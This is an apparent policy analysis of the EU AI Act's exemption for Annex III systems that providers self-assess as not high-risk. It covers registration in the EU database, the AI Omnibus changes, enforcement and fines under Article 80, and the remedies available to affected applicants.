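Friedl and Gasiola's objection about automation bias applies to the tools that the draft treats as preparatory. Bertolini and colleagues explain that the bias arises because people often take a system's output to be objective or expert, and defer more readily when they can't see how the system reached it. They add that a doctor may feel safer from liability following an unexplained diagnosis than overruling it. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey of knowledge workers that linked greater trust in AI to less critical thinking. The survey relied on workers' reports of their own use of generative AI, so it is weak evidence about, say, an indexing tool in a benefits office.

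These arguments are strongest against systems that give an answer, because an official can defer to it, but the Commission already denies the exemption to most of those systems. A tool that makes no recommendation can still influence the official through the material it selects or leaves out. A tool that summarises asylum interviews would probably fail the draft's general tests, because it works on an individual case and selects what matters in it. The Commission treats CV readers and search indexes as preparatory, although they can also leave things out through errors that nobody notices.

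The Commission considers how people are likely to use a system. It classifies software that matches jobseekers with vacancies as high-risk, and notes that caseworkers with many applications may rely on it heavily. But the provider classifies the system before selling it, based on its intended purpose, which doesn't change if recruiters later stop opening the original CVs.

Companies and civil society groups could comment on the draft until July, and their comments may change the final version. Judging by their earlier positions, the organisations that called the exemption a loophole have most reason to oppose the sentence that allows remaining risks. Companies that sell software in components have more reason to oppose the rule that connected parts must be assessed together.

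### The power to change the conditions

The guidelines can only interpret the conditions. To change the conditions, the Commission has to use a delegated act under Article 6(6) to (8). A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers the legislature has given it.

According to Cabral, the Commission can't use this power to add new uses to Annex III or to remove a use from the list entirely. Article 7 governs those changes and has its own tests. In theory, the Commission could write a condition so broad that it effectively removed a listed use, but Cabral thinks this would probably breach Article 6(8), which requires changes to the conditions to be consistent with changes to the annex.

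In its summary of these powers, the European Commission mentions adding and modifying conditions but not its duty to delete one where the evidence requires it. The omission has no legal effect, but deletion is the remedy critics would need if a condition proved too generous. The evidence for deletion may be hard to collect. Companies that want a wider exemption can document their own harmless products, whereas evidence of harm would have to come from exempted systems, whose providers don't have to keep logs.

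## Whether a wrong self-assessment would be found and corrected

Suppose the company with the CV reader claimed the exemption when the tool only sorted CVs into database fields, and kept claiming it after adding the feature that picks the five best candidates. The tool is now legally high-risk, even if the company believes otherwise, but nobody will treat it as high-risk until someone notices the change.

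### The written assessment

Article 6(4) requires the provider to give its written assessment to a national authority on request, but does not set a format, minimum content or retention period. By contrast, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must cover at least the items in Annex IV, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

A provider would still be unwise to write a two-line assessment, because an authority reviewing the exemption has to apply the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. A useful assessment would explain what the tool is for, which condition it meets, why it doesn't profile anyone and which other products use its output.

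The Act gives the public no right to read a provider's written self-assessment, but equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can probably obtain it. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets them request any documentation made under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if necessary.

### The entry in the database

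Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the exempted system in the EU database before selling the system. The Commission runs the database under Article 71, and most of it is meant to be public. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry for an exempted system gives the provider's name and contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, whether it is still on the market, and the condition the provider relies on. The provider must keep the entry up to date, so the company in the example should have changed the stated purpose when it added the ranking feature.

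A high-risk system's entry contains more information than an exempted system's, including what data the system uses, how it works, and the Member States where it is available. Public authorities must register their own use of most high-risk systems but not of exempted ones, so a resident can't learn from the database that the local benefits office uses an exempted tool.

The public can't see entries for certain biometric, policing and migration systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, these go into a secure section open only to the Commission and the authorities that supervise such systems. These entries don't include the condition the provider relies on to claim the exemption, so even the supervisor of a police force's exempted tool has to ask the provider why it is exempt.

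### The attempt to abolish registration

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delete the duty to register exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and hand them over on request. The Commission presented the change as a simplification that would reduce the burden for systems that do low-risk tasks in high-risk areas.

The EU's data protection bodies objected on 20 January 2026. They are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* cites the Commission's estimate that at most 1,485 companies would each save €100, or €148,500 a year in total, which the two bodies called negligible.

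They also warned that deleting the registration requirement would encourage providers to "unduly invoke this exemption without critical analysis". With a public entry, a provider whose claim is weak risks its reputation, and potential customers can check the claim before buying. Authorities also learn from the entry that the system exists, and may then ask for the assessment. Friedl and Gasiola had made much the same argument for registration in 2024, and it is hard to rebut.

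Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion in their agreement of May 2026. Their shared position, set out in recital 22 of the Omnibus, is that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The recital doesn't record which institution wanted the shorter entry. Parliament adopted its position on the final text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June.

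EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now, Amnesty International and six other organisations, welcomed that registration had survived but urged members of Parliament to vote against the law. It complained, among other things, that the entry would no longer show the Member States where a system was on the market or the provider's reasons for exempting it.

The Omnibus deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of Member States from the annex entry for exempted systems. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, so a reader will see that a company claims, say, a "preparatory task", but will not see any explanation of why the label fits.

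Regulators lose the deleted information too, although EDRi described the loss as one for the public database. Providers no longer have to submit it when they register, even to a restricted section. A Portuguese authority searching the database for exempted recruitment tools can't tell from the entries which are sold in Portugal, so it has to contact each provider or find out some other way.

The saving from leaving two items out of the entry looks too small to justify it. The Commission estimated that abolishing the whole entry would save €100 per company, so leaving out two items presumably saves less. The provider must write down its grounds anyway and ought to know where it sells its product.

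### When registration begins

The postponement to December 2027 covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty is in Section 5, which the amended Article 113 doesn't mention, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left this date unchanged, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* describes the registration requirement as formally applicable from that day.

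But Article 49(2) applies to a provider that has concluded that its system is not high-risk "according to Article 6(3)". Article 6(3) is in Section 1, and neither it nor the duty to document the assessment applies to Annex III systems until December 2027. The better reading is that the registration duty has been in force since August 2026 but covers no systems before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act gives December 2027 for the obligations on Annex III systems and no separate date for exempted ones. A cautious provider could register earlier.

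Many older systems may never appear in the database. Under Article 111(2), the rules don't apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, if a single unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are also outside the rules. A provider that launches its CV ranker in November 2027 therefore doesn't need the exemption, and has no reason to register, until it significantly redesigns the product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

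### From a suspicion to a fine

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out the procedure for exempted systems. Market surveillance authorities may carry out checks, including by using the database, and can request a provider's assessment without grounds for suspicion. If an authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification.

In the example, the authority might start with the company's advertising. If the database entry describes a tool that organises CVs, but the company promises on its website to find the five best candidates, the authority has good reason to evaluate the tool. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it must require the company to meet the high-risk requirements and correct the problem, and it may set a deadline. The correction must cover every copy the company has supplied in the EU. If people use the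 tool in other countries, the authority must also tell the Commission and the other Member States its findings. If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority can restrict or withdraw the product.

Article 80 provides for fines if a provider fails to bring the system into compliance by the deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time doesn't face a fine under this article.

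To penalise a provider for a wrong assessment, the authority would have to show what the provider was trying to do. This is fair to a small company that misread a vague condition. It also means that a provider with a plausible but wrong assessment risks little more than having to comply later. The main evidence of the provider's intent will probably be the assessment that the provider itself wrote.

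The maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which EDRi describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Such a company would pay at most about €4.5 million. Each Member State decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a ministry that wrongly exempts its own system may pay nothing.

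The fine for failing to register an exempted system is less certain. The €15 million maximum applies to failing to register a high-risk system under Article 49(1), but the Act doesn't extend it to exempted systems, which are registered under Article 49(2). National law has to set the penalty for those, so it may differ from country to country.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, will handle some cases. The Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for most systems built on such a model by the model's developer or a company in the same group. If a model developer sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would check whether the exemption applied. It can fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, which would include the duty to register. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask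 the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. A recruitment tool built on an unrelated company's model would remain the national authority's responsibility.

### What a rejected applicant can do

A job applicant whom the tool ranked sixth may never learn that it exists, because two rules that could alert the applicant apply only to high-risk systems. An employer must tell people when it uses such a system to make or support decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

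Legally, a wrongly exempted tool was high-risk all along, so the applicant had these rights from the start. In practice, the employer will point to the exemption, and the applicant would have to prove it wrong without the explanation that might have helped.

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, including about an exempted system. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a decision on their own case. Article 80 also doesn't require the employer to reconsider applicants it has already rejected, who would have to rely on employment, equality or data protection law. Data protection law gives people access to their personal data and restricts decisions made solely by automated means, whether or not the system is high-risk.

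Complaints from insiders may be more useful. The provider's employees know what the tool does, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. A competitor that pays for full compliance also has a motive to report a rival that doesn't.

### Authorities and the database in 2026

General enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, but the classification rules do not yet apply, so there can be no record of enforcement against wrongly claimed exemptions. Any forecast has to rely on how well the authorities and the database are prepared.

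The best official evidence suggests that the authorities were set up late. Member States had to designate them by 2 August 2025, but in July 2026 the European Union cited their "delayed establishment", along with late technical standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Legislators thus accepted some of the concerns about enforcement in the organisations' September 2023 statement.

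However, the Omnibus doesn't say how many Member States had designated authorities or how many people work in them. An authority that was designated late might still be well staffed by December 2027, since the postponement gives governments more time to recruit. The Act requires Member States to report on their authorities' funding and staff every two years. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules start.

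The AI Office's resources are uncertain too. The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but both leave the amount to the EU's budget process. Once the Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it can recover the full cost of the investigation from that company, but it still has to pay for checks that find no breach.

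The Commission had put a version of the database online by late August 2026. The front page, the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, described it as the official database but carried the label "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept". The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirmed that providers must register exempted systems and said they would fill in an online form for each one. These pages show that the Commission was building the database, but there is no evidence that it was a working register with real entries.

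The Commission's savings estimate gives a rough idea of the workload. If at most 1,485 companies claim the exemption, each of the 27 Member States would have an average of at most 55. An authority with a few trained staff could read 55 short assessments in a year. The real numbers would be higher, because companies sell across borders and may exempt several products, and testing how a tool works takes much longer than reading about it. Even so, the estimate suggests that governments could afford basic checks on every registered exemption. It also weakens the case against Parliament's abandoned notification procedure, if workload was the reason for dropping it.

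### How traceable an exemption is

The defenders' claim that exempted systems remain traceable holds better for regulators than for the public:

| Information about an exempted system | The public | Market surveillance authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and intended purpose | In the database, except for policing and migration | In the database |
| Condition relied on | In the database, except for policing and migration | In the database, but by request for policing and migration |
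| Reasons why the condition is met | Not available | By request to the provider |
| Countries where it is sold | Not available | By request to the provider |
| Organisations that use it | Not available | By investigation |

A journalist or trade union can still notice and report an obvious mismatch between a product's stated purpose and its advertising. That would probably be enough for the CV ranker, but it wouldn't be enough for an accurately described search tool that officials have come to depend on. Finding that kind of influence requires observing how people work with the tool, and neither the database entry nor the provider's assessment has to include such evidence.

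Tracing a system also depends on the provider having registered it. A company can decide that its product isn't on the Annex III list at all, and then it writes no assessment under Article 6(4) and makes no entry. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), so the authority would have to use its general powers and find the product without the database. Registering a doubtful exemption makes it easier for authorities to find, so the companies most willing to break the rules have the least reason to register.
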